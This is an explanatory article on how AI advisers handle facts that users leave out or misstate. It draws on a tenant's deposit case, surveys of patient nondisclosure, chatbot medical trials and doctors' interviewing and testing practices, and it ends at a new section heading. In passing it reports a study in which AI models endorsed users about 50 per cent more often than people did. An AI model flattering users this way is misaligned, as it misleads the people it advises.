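# How AI advisers should reason about facts a user may be withholding

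## What goes wrong when an adviser knows only what the user says?

People ask AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for advice about illnesses, debts, trouble at work and disputes with landlords. The assistant often has only the user's account, which may leave out something important or contain something false. It still has to decide how far to trust that account, whether to ask a question before answering, and how confident to be. Doctors and lawyers often face this problem and have habits for dealing with it, but many of those habits depend on things a chatbot lacks.

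A tenant in England has moved out of a rented flat. She writes that she left it clean and undamaged but the landlord is refusing to return her deposit, and she asks whether a claim for it will succeed. The assistant replies that her prospects are good, because a landlord needs a ground for keeping a deposit and she has mentioned none. *Leaving early or breaking your tenancy agreement*, a guide from the housing charity Shelter, gives much the same general rule: the landlord should not keep the deposit unless the tenant broke the agreement or did something that cost the landlord money. The reply is hard to fault as an answer to the question she asked.

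But she did not pay the last month's rent. Shelter's *Unpaid rent and bills* states without qualification that a landlord in England can keep a deposit for unpaid rent, and the position in California is generally the same, according to California Courts' *Guide to security deposits in California*. If the debt is as large as the deposit, she has no money to recover, and she will find this out when the landlord produces the rent account. The assistant's reply is correct in law and logic for the facts in her message, but it is wrong for her because she left out the unpaid rent.

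The unpaid rent is a decisive fact, meaning one that would change the advice if the adviser knew it. Most of what people leave out is not decisive. The tenant also didn't mention why she moved or what the neighbours were like, and those omissions did no harm. Whether a fact is decisive also depends on the question. If she had asked only how to contact the deposit scheme, the unpaid rent would not have changed the answer.

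*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related but more formal idea. It treats a problem as a collection of known and unknown variables connected by rules, and considers every complete state of affairs that fits what the adviser knows. If all of those states give the same answer, the adviser can answer. If they don't, the adviser needs to know more variables, and a "sufficient set" is a group of variables whose values would determine the answer, whatever they turned out to be. A decisive fact has to meet a weaker requirement, since it only needs to change the advice.

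In their animal-guessing example, the hidden animal can swim and may be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. If it is a shark, one question about gills is enough to identify it. If it is a penguin, the guesser must also ask about eggs and feathers to rule out the other candidates. Deposit claims like the tenant's are lopsided in the same way. Large arrears alone can defeat a claim, but no single fact can establish one, because a landlord who has received all the rent may still point to damage or cleaning. A favourable answer therefore depends on many unstated facts, any of which may turn out to be false.

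### Four ways for a fact to go wrong

The tenant's message could have come about in several ways, and the differences matter for what an adviser can do about it.

A user may leave out a fact because she doesn't know it. Suppose she had a rolling tenancy, one with no fixed end date, and left without giving proper notice. Shelter explains that she remains responsible for rent until the tenancy legally ends. She can therefore owe rent for time after she moved out while honestly believing she is paid up.

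A user may know a fact without knowing that it matters. Some tenants skip the last month's rent because they worry about getting their deposit back on time, and Shelter warns them that the rent is still due on the normal date unless the landlord agrees otherwise. A tenant who did this may ask about her deposit without mentioning the unpaid rent, because she thinks the two are separate or that one has already cancelled the other.

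She may know about the arrears, and know that they count against her, but withhold this from the adviser, perhaps because she is embarrassed or wants a confident paragraph to forward to the landlord.

Or she may misstate it, and write that she always paid in full.

A tenant may leave out a debt without any bad motive, because she doesn't know about it or doesn't see that it is relevant. To see that the unpaid rent affects her deposit, she would need some of the knowledge she came to the adviser for. Lou and Shin (2026) make this point in *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* about people who go to court without a lawyer. Before any legal reasoning starts, a lawyer has picked the relevant facts out of the client's story and worked out what stage the case has reached. Selecting those facts takes skill, and a layperson can be expected to do it badly, so it would be a mistake to infer from the gap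 alone that she was hiding something.

An adviser cannot tell from a message alone why the user left out a fact. A tenant who is unaware of a fact about the rent, one who thinks it irrelevant and one who is concealing it can all send exactly the same message. It therefore helps to have a term that is neutral about motive. An omitted fact is any relevant fact that the user has not stated. A withheld fact is an omitted fact that the user knows and has chosen not to state.

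A second distinction concerns what the adviser hears, regardless of what the user was thinking. *MedDialBench* (Luo, Jiang and Wu, 2026), a test in which language models play doctor to simulated patients, separates information deficit from information pollution. A deficit means that true information is missing from what the adviser has heard, and pollution means that false information has been added. In one case, a patient has a harmless form of vertigo that comes in short spells. Concealing how short the spells are creates a deficit, while inventing slurred speech and blurred vision, which point towards a brief interruption of the brain's blood supply, creates pollution.

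A user can pollute an account without lying. Luo and colleagues also count a patient's sincere misconceptions about an illness as pollution, and the unaware tenant would pollute her own account if she added, honestly, that she owed nothing. Pollution is awkward because the false statement fills a gap that might have prompted a question. An adviser who has heard nothing about rent may think to ask about it, but has no obvious reason to ask after hearing that it is paid.

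### Two kinds of confidence

The assistant's confidence that the tenant would get her money back can be measured in two ways. Confidence on the stated facts is how likely a conclusion is if the user's account is true and complete. Overall confidence also accounts for the chance that the user omitted or misstated facts. The assistant was right to have high confidence on the stated facts, but its overall confidence should have been lower, by an amount that depends on how often tenants in such disputes owe rent and how often those who owe it say so.

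Confidence based on the stated facts and overall confidence can also be close. If a tenant pastes in her whole agreement and asks whether it mentions a fee for late rent, she can have omitted very little. And overall confidence in the user's case is not always the lower of the two. A Californian tenant might write only that she broke her lease early and expects to lose her deposit. On those facts her prospects are poor. But if she left because of recent violence against her or someone she lived with, and gave the written notice that the law requires, the landlord cannot use the deposit to cover rent for the time after she ended the lease, as California Courts explain. She might well find the violence hard to bring up, and an adviser who assumes that omitted facts only hurt the user's case will miss it.

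More knowledge of the law would not have helped with either tenant. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, argue that this uncertainty cannot be "trained away", because it arises when the user types the question, not when the developer trains the model. Their example is a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out. A model that knew every release date would still need to know which country the user had in mind. They add that the list of things that might be missing is endless, unlike the blank cells in a table, whose columns are at least visible. They also describe three poor ways for an assistant to cope. It can ask so many questions that the user gives up, overwhelm the user with an answer that covers every possibility, or fill the gap with its own assumptions and answer as though the user had stated them. The reply to the tenant did the last of these, assuming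 that she had paid the rent without giving her any way to see that it had made that assumption.

An assistant is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right, so that about eight in ten of the answers it gives with eighty per cent confidence are correct. A common way to check this is to group answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its success rate. In an exam question, the stated facts are true and complete by stipulation, so confidence in the answer given those facts is the same as overall confidence in the answer. An assistant could therefore be perfectly calibrated on law exams but badly overconfident with tenants, who may leave out facts. Lou and Shin make a closely related complaint that the standard legal tests for language models use facts experts have already put in order, and so measure performance at its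 best. To find out whether an assistant's overall confidence is calibrated, one has to score its answers against the tenant's real situation, including the rent account.

The overall confidence figure predicts what will happen to the user, but it doesn't show why confidence is low, and the reason determines what to do next. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) makes this case with software agents, language models that carry out tasks in several steps. An agent looking for a shirt may report low confidence because the shop has many similar shirts, in which case it should choose carefully, or because the customer never gave a size, in which case it should ask. Matsnev therefore has the agent report two numbers, one for its confidence in the action given its current understanding of the task and one for its doubt about whether the customer has fully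 specified the goal. The tenant's case differs slightly because her goal is clear, while the adviser's knowledge of her circumstances is incomplete. The distinction is still useful, because "I have not heard about the rent" gives her something to add and "the law here is unsettled" does not.

### What other advisers can check

Statisticians often divide uncertainty into reducible and irreducible parts. Kirchhof and colleagues point out that uncertainty about a missing fact can be either, depending on what the adviser can do. It is irreducible if the adviser must answer from the message alone, but reducible if the adviser can ask a question or check another source, as doctors and lawyers usually can.

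A doctor can examine the patient, read earlier notes and order a scan. Luo and colleagues, whose simulated patients can only talk, excluded from their test any cases that depended on a physical examination or imaging. A lawyer can ask for documents, which in the tenant's case would be the tenancy agreement and records of the payments, such as the bank and benefit statements, rent book or emails that Shelter suggests. Any of these could show the tenant a debt she did not know about, without anyone having to accuse her of anything.

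The other party can reveal what the user leaves out. When an English landlord and tenant cannot agree about a deposit, the deposit scheme offers to resolve the dispute, and one scheme, mydeposits, asks both sides for evidence. Any rent arrears will come out there whether or not the tenant mentions them. Sometimes the tenant already has the landlord's case in writing. A Californian landlord has 21 days after the tenant moves out to return the deposit or send an itemised statement of what was deducted and why, so an adviser who asks to see that statement may learn about the unpaid rent in a minute. A chatbot that has only the tenant's summary of the dispute learns only what she took from the statement.

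Human advisers can also revisit their advice. A doctor can ask the patient to come back if the dizziness persists, and a lawyer can change the advice when the landlord's reply arrives. A conversation with a chatbot may end with the answer. The tenant can return with the landlord's letter, but she has to think of doing so. Lou and Shin observe that the people most likely to describe their case poorly to a model are also the least equipped to notice that its answer is wrong.

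Some assistants can now draw on more than what the user says in a conversation. Users can upload files, so the tenant could attach her bank statements. An assistant that remembers earlier conversations might already know about the arrears if she had asked it in the spring for help with a message apologising for late rent. This has gone furthest in medicine. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 23, 2026) announced that users in the United States could begin connecting their medical records and Apple Health data. ChatGPT can then compare a new test result with older ones without relying on the patient to remember them. The feature's help page, OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT*, says it is meant to support medical care and is not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

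Medical records connected to ChatGPT help most when the user is honest. They can supply a result that the patient never knew or a medicine that the patient did not think worth mentioning. They can also be out of date, which is presumably why users can mark a medicine as no longer current or add a missing condition. They help much less when a user is deliberately withholding something, because users decide which accounts, if any, to connect and when ChatGPT may draw on them. A patient who would rather not discuss a diagnosis can leave that clinic's records unconnected.

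## How much do people leave out, and why?

Most of the figures on deliberate withholding come from medicine. *Prevalence of and Factors Associated With Patient Nondisclosure of Medically Relevant Information* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2018) reports two online surveys from 2015, covering 4,510 adults in the United States in total. One sample of 2,011 people, with an average age of 36, came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small tasks for pay. The other, of 2,499 people aged 50 or over, came from a commercial survey panel. The researchers asked whether respondents had "ever avoided telling" a doctor, nurse or other clinician any of seven kinds of information. In the younger sample 81.1 per cent had done so, compared with 61.4 per cent in the older one.

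Much of what they withheld was mundane. Most often, they had hidden that they disagreed with the clinician's recommendation (45.7 per cent of the younger sample and 31.4 per cent of the older) or that they didn't understand the clinician's instructions (31.8 and 24.3 per cent). Fewer people had concealed facts about medicines, though these are often the facts that would change a prescription. For example, 15.5 and 10.4 per cent had deliberately not mentioned a medicine they were taking.

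The headline figures sound worse than they are, because "ever" covers a lifetime of appointments. A patient who once pretended to understand instructions counts the same as one who conceals something at every visit. The figures for single items probably make withholding look too rare. In the younger sample, 13.9 per cent had hidden taking someone else's prescription medicine, but that is a share of all respondents, many of whom presumably never took any. An adviser needs to know what share of people with an awkward fact to tell leave it out.

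The follow-up *Assessment of Patient Nondisclosures to Clinicians of Experiencing Imminent Threats* (Levy, Scherer and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to that number. It used the same respondents' answers about depression, suicidal thoughts, abuse and sexual assault, and counted only people who had experienced at least one of the four. Of these, 47.5 per cent in the younger sample and 40.0 per cent in the older had kept at least one from a clinician. For abuse alone, the rate was about 42 per cent in both samples.

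Neither sample was random, so the percentages may not hold for the American population, let alone for people typing to a chatbot. They also depend on people reporting their own concealment. Levy and colleagues expect that respondents who weren't frank underreported it, which would make the true rates higher. A respondent who once told a doctor everything about her depression except how bad it was might or might not have counted that as withholding.

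The surveys are more useful for understanding motives. Respondents could tick several reasons for each thing they withheld. The table shows how often they ticked each of the more common reasons in the 2018 study, as a share of withheld items.

| Reason for not telling the clinician | Younger sample | Older sample |
|---|---|---|
| Did not want a judgement or a lecture | 81.8% | 64.1% |
| Did not want to hear how harmful the behaviour was | 75.7% | 61.1% |
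| Embarrassment | 60.9% | 49.9% |
| Did not want to seem a difficult patient | 50.8% | 38.1% |
| Did not want to take up more of the clinician's time | 45.2% | 35.9% |
| Did not think it mattered | 38.6% | 32.9% |
| Did not want it in the medical record | 34.5% | 30.6% |
| Did not want to have to make a difficult change | 32.7% | 35.2% |

People may have constructed these explanations afterwards, as Levy and colleagues concede, but hardly any of the explanations involve deceiving the doctor to get something. For more than a third of the items they withheld, people in the younger sample said they had not thought the information mattered, like the tenant who thinks her unpaid rent has nothing to do with her deposit. The surveys cannot count patients who never thought to mention a fact, because those patients have no memory of avoiding it.

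### Omission without a motive

A medical trial at Oxford was designed to find out whether chatbots help the public, but it is also useful here because people describing someone else's illness have nothing to be embarrassed about. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the United Kingdom and used ten scenarios written with doctors, ranging from a common cold to a bleed on the brain. Participants had to work out what was wrong and what to do about it, as though they were at home. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either a chatbot running on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or whatever source they preferred.

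When the researchers gave the models the scenarios directly, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases and the right course of action in 56.3 per cent. Participants who used the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5 per cent of cases and the right course of action in less than 44.2 per cent, no better than people without a chatbot.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations by hand. According to the journal publisher's press release, Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), participants often gave the model incomplete or incorrect information. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from users, according to a New York Times report reprinted as The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). One participant described severe stomach pains lasting an hour but left out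 details that would probably have pointed to gallstones, such as where the pain was and how often it came. The model suggested indigestion. Two others had the same scenario, a bleed on the brain, and both mentioned a bad headache, a stiff neck and trouble with light. One added that the headache was the worst ever and had come on suddenly, and the model told her to seek emergency care. It told the other that she might have a migraine and should rest in a dark room.

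Omission explains only part of the fall from 94.9 to 34.5 per cent. The models sometimes gave misleading information, and Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* adds that some participants ignored a correct diagnosis. Thirty conversations are too few to show precisely how much each cause contributed. But the trial does establish that people leave out decisive facts that are in front of them and that they have no reason to hide. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* gives the simplest explanation, that users often did not know what information the model needed.

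All three models in the trial date from 2024 or earlier. According to figures OpenAI gave the New York Times, ChatGPT now asks follow-up questions about six times as often as the version in the trial did. Nobody seems to have repeated the trial with newer models. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) takes up the trial's argument, but it uses four scripted conversations that open with incomplete messages, so it adds no evidence about how people behave.

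The closest newer test with real people is *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), in which a team at Google had 13,917 Fitbit app users describe their own symptoms to one of five versions of an assistant built on Gemini. One version let the user lead the conversation and decide what to say. The other four interviewed the user first, some with the standard questions medical students learn and some with questions the model chose. For the 1,228 participants who reported a clinician's diagnosis, the researchers compared it with the assistant's five most likely diagnoses. The interviewing versions were on average 27.57 per cent more accurate than the user-led version, and the type of questions they asked made no significant difference.

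This accuracy isn't comparable with the Oxford figure of 34.5 per cent. Breda and colleagues scored the assistant's list, whereas Bean and colleagues scored what the participant concluded, and some of the Fitbit users already had their diagnosis when they began to type, which may have shaped how they described the illness. The comparison among the five versions is more reliable because users were assigned to them at random. The most likely reason for the difference between versions is that many users had relevant facts that they gave only when asked. Doctors have seen this too. Levy and colleagues cite a review of studies of cancer patients who used complementary or alternative medicine, in which between 20 and 77 per cent had not told their clinicians. One of the most common reasons was that the clinician had not asked.

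In a small experiment, *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly counted the facts people left out of legal questions. It used 50 Chinese civil judgments, each of which depended on two disputed points, and two legal experts marked the most important fact for each point. Sixteen undergraduates, eight of them law students, read the plaintiff's claims and the facts of each case for two minutes. They then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether the claims would succeed. The law students included 86.6 per cent of the marked facts, and the others included 68.1 per cent.

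The laypeople's texts were only slightly shorter than the law students', averaging 158 tokens (words or pieces of words) against 174, but they left out important facts more often. Of the laypeople's 400 texts, 79 contained neither of the two marked facts and 97 contained only one, so 44 per cent lacked something the experts considered necessary for a firm answer. For the law students the figure was about 21 per cent. One writer asked whether he could sue a neighbour who had taken 500 bundles of his cornstalks. He mentioned that the two of them had signed a document after the police mediated an earlier quarrel over a sheep, but he left out its terms, and the case depended on whether it gave her the cornstalks.

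Sixteen students are a weak basis for a percentage, even if they wrote 800 texts. They also had two minutes to read about a stranger's lawsuit, while a real plaintiff has lived through hers and would forget less of it. But she would also have reasons to slant her account, which the students lacked. These two differences would have opposite effects on how much she left out, and the experiment can't show which effect is larger. The gap between the two groups is better evidence than either group's figure alone, since both read the same material for the same time. It supports Lou and Shin's claim that picking out the relevant facts is a legal skill.

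### Do people tell a machine more than a person?

Several of the reasons in the table apply only when the listener is human. A chatbot has no other patients waiting, and a user may not care whether it finds her difficult. If people withhold facts because they are embarrassed in front of another person, we would expect them to tell an AI adviser more than they tell a doctor.

Some evidence suggests that people withhold less from a machine than from a person. *Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (2025), a paper on AI voice interviewers, summarises years of survey research in which people were more forthcoming on sensitive topics when they answered an automated questionnaire than when a person interviewed them. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), a field study of AI health coaching, participants said they had told the system things they would not normally be comfortable telling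 other people, such as the death of a relative. One said this was because it was "not an actual person". People do confide serious matters to chatbots. Among the high-disclosure conversations that users donated for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), 18.0 per cent involved suicidal thoughts and 17.5 per cent involved substance use. But that study has no human listener for comparison, and people who donate their chats may be unusually open.

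Experiments that compare human and AI interviewers give more mixed results. In *Can AI interview?*, Rogers and Carlsen (2026) randomly assigned 41 university students to a text interview with either a person or an AI system. The AI drew out about 65 per cent more text per interview, but it did so by asking more than twice as many questions. Only students interviewed by the AI skipped any questions, so students found the AI easier to refuse. For an adviser who needs one particular fact about the rent, a skipped question may matter more than the extra text.

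*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest contrary result. In the study, 373 people imagined a mental health consultation with a doctor in the room, a doctor on a phone screen, or a chatbot. The conversation was the same in all three cases and ended with a question about seeing or hearing things that others don't. Willingness to disclose averaged 4.78 for the doctor in the room, 4.23 for the doctor on the screen and 3.85 for the chatbot.

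The gap between the chatbot and the doctor in the room is unlikely to be due to chance, but the gap between the chatbot and the doctor on the screen could be, so part of the reluctance may be towards typing rather than towards machines. The on-screen comparison was weak, though, because people in that group tended to agree, when the researchers checked, that they had been dealing with a machine. All the participants were also predicting their own behaviour in an imagined scene, and Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Actual Self-disclosure to Anthropomorphic AI Chatbots*, found that what people actually share with a chatbot follows different mechanisms from what they say they would share.

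Other work suggests that people's beliefs about the listener matter, and the listener's purpose seems to matter too. In PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, Guy Laban of Ben-Gurion University says that people in his earlier studies told a human partner more than a robot or chatbot on first meeting. In the newer experiment, people disclosed more to a chatbot when the researchers introduced it as a human. *Job seekers mask their emotions and act more analytical* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people who knew that an AI was assessing them for a job or a college place presented themselves as more analytical and less emotional. An AI that assesses people may therefore lose any candour it gains by not being human.

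This evidence gives an AI adviser no good reason to assume that its users are more open than a doctor's patients. Users may well tell it more about grief and shame. There is much less reason to expect them to tell it more about unpaid rent, because a tenant who leaves that out most likely doesn't see that it's relevant, and talking to an AI instead of a person doesn't help her see it.

### Good reasons for keeping quiet

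Some people are right to withhold facts deliberately, for example to protect their privacy. Levy and colleagues found that when respondents had kept depression, abuse or the other threats from a clinician, more than half of the time they did not want the information in their medical record. Some wanted to avoid consequences such as having to take antidepressants or see a therapist. A patient who weighs those consequences and says nothing may be making a mistake about her health, but she isn't trying to cheat anyone.

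Chatbot users have similar worries about where their information goes. In interviews for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (2026), almost all of the chatbot users said they shared more when the chatbot seemed empathetic. A few kept to text because they thought they would reveal things by accident in a voice conversation. The tenant might hesitate to type that she owes a month's rent, since a written admission could be awkward if the dispute went further, and the law may not protect a conversation with a chatbot as it protects one with a lawyer.

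An adviser can often do without the facts people most want to keep private. Participants in *Chatbot-assisted self-assessment (CASA)*, a study of a sexual health chatbot, were more comfortable giving it sensitive health information than details that would identify them. The tenant can leave out her name and address without affecting her claim. The adviser does need to know which country she rented in, but she can say that without revealing who she is.

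A user may also hide which side she is on. Suppose the tenant writes that a landlord is keeping a former tenant's deposit, sets out the facts, and asks who is in the right. She has withheld her role to get a more honest answer, which is reasonable if assistants tend to favour whoever is asking. CXM's *Customers Confess to AI What They Would Never Tell Your Team*, a trade article, mentions a Stanford study from 2026 in which AI models endorsed users about 50 per cent more often than other people did. An assistant can say who is entitled to the money without knowing her role, because her role doesn't affect the answer. It would need to know her role if she then asked what to do next, because a tenant has to make a claim and a landlord has to answer one.

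## How do doctors work with histories that may be incomplete?

Doctors find omitted facts mainly through the medical history, an interview in which the patient describes the illness and its background. The interview usually follows the same order, and each step catches a different kind of omission.

Doctors start with an open question such as "What brings you in today?", because the patient may know something important that the doctor would never think to ask about. Doctors often interrupt within the first minute, which *The role of interviewing in endocrine practice* warns against. Even a patient who isn't interrupted may stop before raising every concern. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, patients bring about three concerns to a primary care visit, and the opening question often draws out only one.

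One easy way to get a fuller history is to ask whether there is something else, though the answer can depend on whether the doctor says "some" or "any". *Asking about self-harm during risk assessment in psychosocial assessments* (McCabe, Bergen and colleagues, 2023) describes a randomised trial in which doctors asked patients whether they had "some" or "any" other concerns. The doctors who said "some" drew out more concerns and left fewer of them unaddressed. "Any" is used mostly in negative sentences, such as "I don't have any plans", so using it in a question encourages patients to say no.

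The doctor then asks narrower questions to get more detail about what the patient has already mentioned. For pain, the doctor asks when it started, what makes it better or worse, what it feels like, where it is, how bad it is and how it changes over time. A doctor following that list would have asked about both details missing from the stomach pain case in the Oxford trial, which were where the pain was and how often it came.

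A patient may still not mention a symptom that she hasn't noticed or thinks is unrelated. Medical students interviewed for *Educational Impact of Generalist–Specialist Collaborative Outpatient Training for Medical Students* recognised that open questions can miss such symptoms, and learned to look for them with closed questions. Doctors do this systematically with a routine list of questions about medicines, allergies, past illnesses, alcohol, smoking and each system of the body, so the patient doesn't have to know what is relevant.

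Allen, Mushi and colleagues (2013), in *How experiences become data*, measured how much a checklist adds to a general question about health. Staff on two drug trials, in South Africa and Tanzania, asked participants the general question and then went straight on to the checklist. Some participants who added something on the checklist later gave a long interview. In Tanzania, 80 patients reported 285 items of medical history in answer to the general question and 245 more on the checklist. Interviews with 16 of these patients produced another 15 items. Participants explained that they had forgotten things, thought them irrelevant or been afraid to report them.

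None of the extra items changed anyone's eligibility for the trials, though, and staff rated all the extra side effects as mild. A checklist can be more useful when there are more important facts to find. Kermott, Kuhle and colleagues (2012), in *The diagnostic yield of the first episode of a periodic health evaluation*, followed 491 people through a first full check-up and found that 71 per cent of the new diagnoses did not come from the patient's own complaints. Examinations and tests, rather than questions, presumably led to many of those diagnoses.

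Finally, the doctor summarises the story and asks whether it is right. This mostly catches errors, such as a misheard dose or a wrong date, but it also gives the patient a last chance to add something. *A reflection on ethical and methodological challenges of using separate interviews* shows how much a closing question can matter. A researcher in rural South Africa interviewed a 15-year-old girl whose grandmother suspected that she was pregnant. The girl didn't raise the subject until the researcher asked, at the end, whether she wanted to say anything else.

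### Asking about what people would rather not say

These steps help less with withheld facts, because drawing those out with questions depends more on the patient's willingness to answer than on their ability to.

Doctors can present the behaviour as common: "Many people miss doses of this medicine. How often does that happen to you?" They can also explain why the question matters: "This painkiller can be dangerous with alcohol, so I need to know how much you drink." The first approach should help patients who fear a lecture, and the second should help those who think the fact is unimportant. Both reasons were common in the surveys by Levy and colleagues. These expectations are based on the motives patients reported, not on a trial of the wording.

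Explaining the question can also backfire. McCabe and colleagues analysed videos of 46 assessments of people who had come to an English emergency department because of suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Clinicians tied some questions to discharge, such as whether the patient could stay safe at home. A patient who wants to leave then knows which answer to give. The tenant would also know if the adviser said, "You should win as long as you paid all the rent. Did you?" The adviser could more safely explain how a truthful answer protects her, for example from the risk of paying for a claim that the landlord can defeat.

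Patients' answers also varied widely with the grammar of the question. They disclosed self-harm in answer to 8 per cent of the closed questions that invited a no, but 65 per cent of those that invited a yes. Clinicians chose their own wording, so they may have asked more of the questions that invited a yes when a patient already seemed more at risk, although McCabe and colleagues found no sign of this in an earlier study. Open questions brought longer answers, often with mixed feelings that a yes or no would have hidden. By the same reasoning, "How did the rent account stand when you left?" is a better question for the tenant than "You don't have any arrears, do you?"

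Doctors also promise confidentiality and explain its limits. *A Matter of Trust*, a paper on treating children and adolescents, reports that even brief conversations about confidentiality appear to make adolescents more willing to disclose sensitive matters. It also cites a study in which most adolescents had never had such a conversation with their mental health provider.

Doctors often see adolescents alone for part of the visit, because a promise of confidentiality means little with a parent in the room. Teenagers interviewed for *Adolescent perspectives about their participation in alcohol intervention research in emergency care* said that a parent's presence could discourage truthful answers about drinking. Privacy doesn't change every answer, though. Many of the adolescents in *Considerations of Privacy and Confidentiality in Developing a Clinical Support Tool* said that a web questionnaire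 about tobacco would not make them more honest, but many of them had never smoked and had "nothing to hide", and one expected friends to answer differently.

When abuse is possible, the person who came with the patient may be the abuser. A doctor who asks about abuse in front of that person is unlikely to hear the truth and may put the patient in danger.

### Checking whatever the patient says

Doctors test for a few facts even when the patient has given a clear answer. Pregnancy is the best-known example. *A is for aphorism* (Doust, 2012) cites a 1989 study by Ramoska and colleagues in an American emergency department, in which 7 per cent of the women who said there was no chance of pregnancy were pregnant. In two later American studies, the figures were 0.3 per cent and zero, perhaps because women now have sensitive home tests. The 0.3 per cent comes from *Patient history and physician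 suspicion accurately exclude pregnancy* (Minnerop, Garra and colleagues), in which about 12 per cent of all the women were pregnant, so a woman's denial was very good evidence that she was not.

Doust nevertheless recommends pregnancy testing even when suspicion is very low. A woman with abdominal pain may have an ectopic pregnancy, one growing outside the womb, which can kill her. Doust calculates that even if 99 per cent of women who deny being pregnant are right, a general practitioner who does one test a day will see about three unexpected positives a year.

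Let *p* be the chance that the denial is wrong, *L* the harm of missing the pregnancy and *c* the cost of an accurate test. Testing is worthwhile when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, or equivalently when *p* is greater than *c*/*L*. If a miss is ten thousand times as bad as a test, a doctor should test whenever *p* is above 0.01 per cent, even if she is almost sure the patient is right.

The doctor can make this calculation without thinking that the patient is lying, because *p* includes honest mistakes. Mead (1994), in *Ability of History Taking Alone to Identify Early Pregnancies*, tested 326 health workers who had denied being pregnant before a measles vaccination. Three were pregnant. Two of them had been unable to give an exact date for their last period, and may well not have known they were pregnant.

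When a wrong answer would do less harm, doctors can rely on the patient's word. The CDC, the US public health agency, tells clinicians in *How To Be Reasonably Certain that a Patient Is Not Pregnant* that they need not test everyone before starting contraception. They can instead ask about specific facts, such as whether the patient's period began within the last seven days. When the answers on this checklist rule pregnancy out, they are right 99 to 100 per cent of the time, about as often as the denials in the later emergency department studies. The CDC's rule differs because starting most contraceptives during an unnoticed pregnancy does little harm. A coil raises the risk of miscarriage and infection if the patient is pregnant, so the CDC tells clinicians to wait until they are reasonably certain she is not.

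Doctors have a similar reason to test for paracetamol (acetaminophen in the United States) after an intentional overdose. It often causes no clear symptoms for the first 12 to 24 hours, but the antidote works less well if doctors give it late, and the patient's liver may fail. Alyahya, Alalshaikh and colleagues (2025), in *The clinical value of screening for acetaminophen in all patients*, reviewed records from a hospital in Riyadh and found 1,282 overdose patients who had denied taking any. Eight of them, or 0.6 per cent, had a detectable level in their blood, and two received the antidote. One of the two had taken several different medicines and could name only two of them, so she seems more likely to have forgotten the paracetamol than to have lied about it.

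That is one treated patient for every 641 tests. Earlier studies found very different rates of detectable levels among patients who denied taking paracetamol, with 23 of 320 in one study and none of 136 in another. Alyahya and colleagues would keep testing because missing a case is so serious. But some hospitals have no test and must send patients a long way for one, which makes *c* much larger. Bentur and colleagues proposed in 2011 that doctors might skip the test for patients who deny both taking paracetamol and taking more than one drug. That would miss some people, since two of the Riyadh patients with detectable levels had come in after taking a single drug and had denied taking paracetamol.

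### When a denial changes little

There is no blood test for suicidal thoughts, and a denial of them is weaker evidence than a denial of pregnancy. Smith, Kim and colleagues (2013), in *Suicide Risk Assessment Received Prior to Suicide Death*, examined the records of American veterans with a history of depression. Clinicians had asked 73 of those who died by suicide about suicidal thoughts at their last visit, and 62 of them (85 per cent) had denied any. To see how much a denial indicates, we have to compare that rate with the rate among matched patients who were still alive, where 47 of the 49 asked (96 per cent) had denied such thoughts. Dividing 85 by 96 gives about 0.89, so a denial lowers the estimated odds of suicide by roughly a tenth. The numbers are small enough that even this reduction could be due to chance.

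Pooled results suggest a somewhat larger effect. McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues (2019), in *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide*, combined 71 studies and found that about 59 per cent of people who later died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed, compared with 86 per cent of those who did not die by suicide. On those figures, not expressing suicidal thoughts lowers the estimated odds of suicide by about a third, though the studies varied widely.

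Patients who give a reassuring answer are at lower risk, but there are so many of them that they can still account for many deaths. Simon and colleagues (2016), in *Risk of Suicide Attempt and Suicide Death*, followed about 510,000 outpatients who had filled in a depression questionnaire. Over two years, the risk of suicide was about 0.04 per cent among those who answered "not at all" to a question on thoughts of death or self-harm, and 0.19 per cent among those who answered "nearly every day". Yet people who had answered "not at all" accounted for 36 per cent of the suicides within 30 days of a questionnaire.

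These figures don't show how many people concealed their thoughts, because someone can answer truthfully and be in crisis a few days later. Studies that ask people twice within a short time give better evidence of concealment. Psychiatric News' *Half of Patients With Suicidal Thoughts Deny It* (2021) describes a review by the psychologist Joseph Obegi that includes one such study. Nearly 60 per cent of those who had reported suicidal thoughts in an app denied them in a telephone interview less than 24 hours later. Obegi says patients fear shame, stigma and being put in hospital, and he attributes the problem to how clinicians ask and respond.

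If patients' answers about suicidal thoughts are such a poor guide to risk, it makes sense to offer some help without waiting for a disclosure. *Time to suicide after psychiatric inpatient discharge* (Berge, Fröding Saric and colleagues, 2026) examined 140 people in Sweden who died by suicide within three months of leaving psychiatric care. Doctors had recorded suicidal thoughts at the last consultation for only 23 of them, with no data for another 18. Berge and colleagues suggest following up promptly with everyone after discharge, which, like the paracetamol test, doesn't depend on deciding whom to believe.

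### Relatives, records and pill boxes

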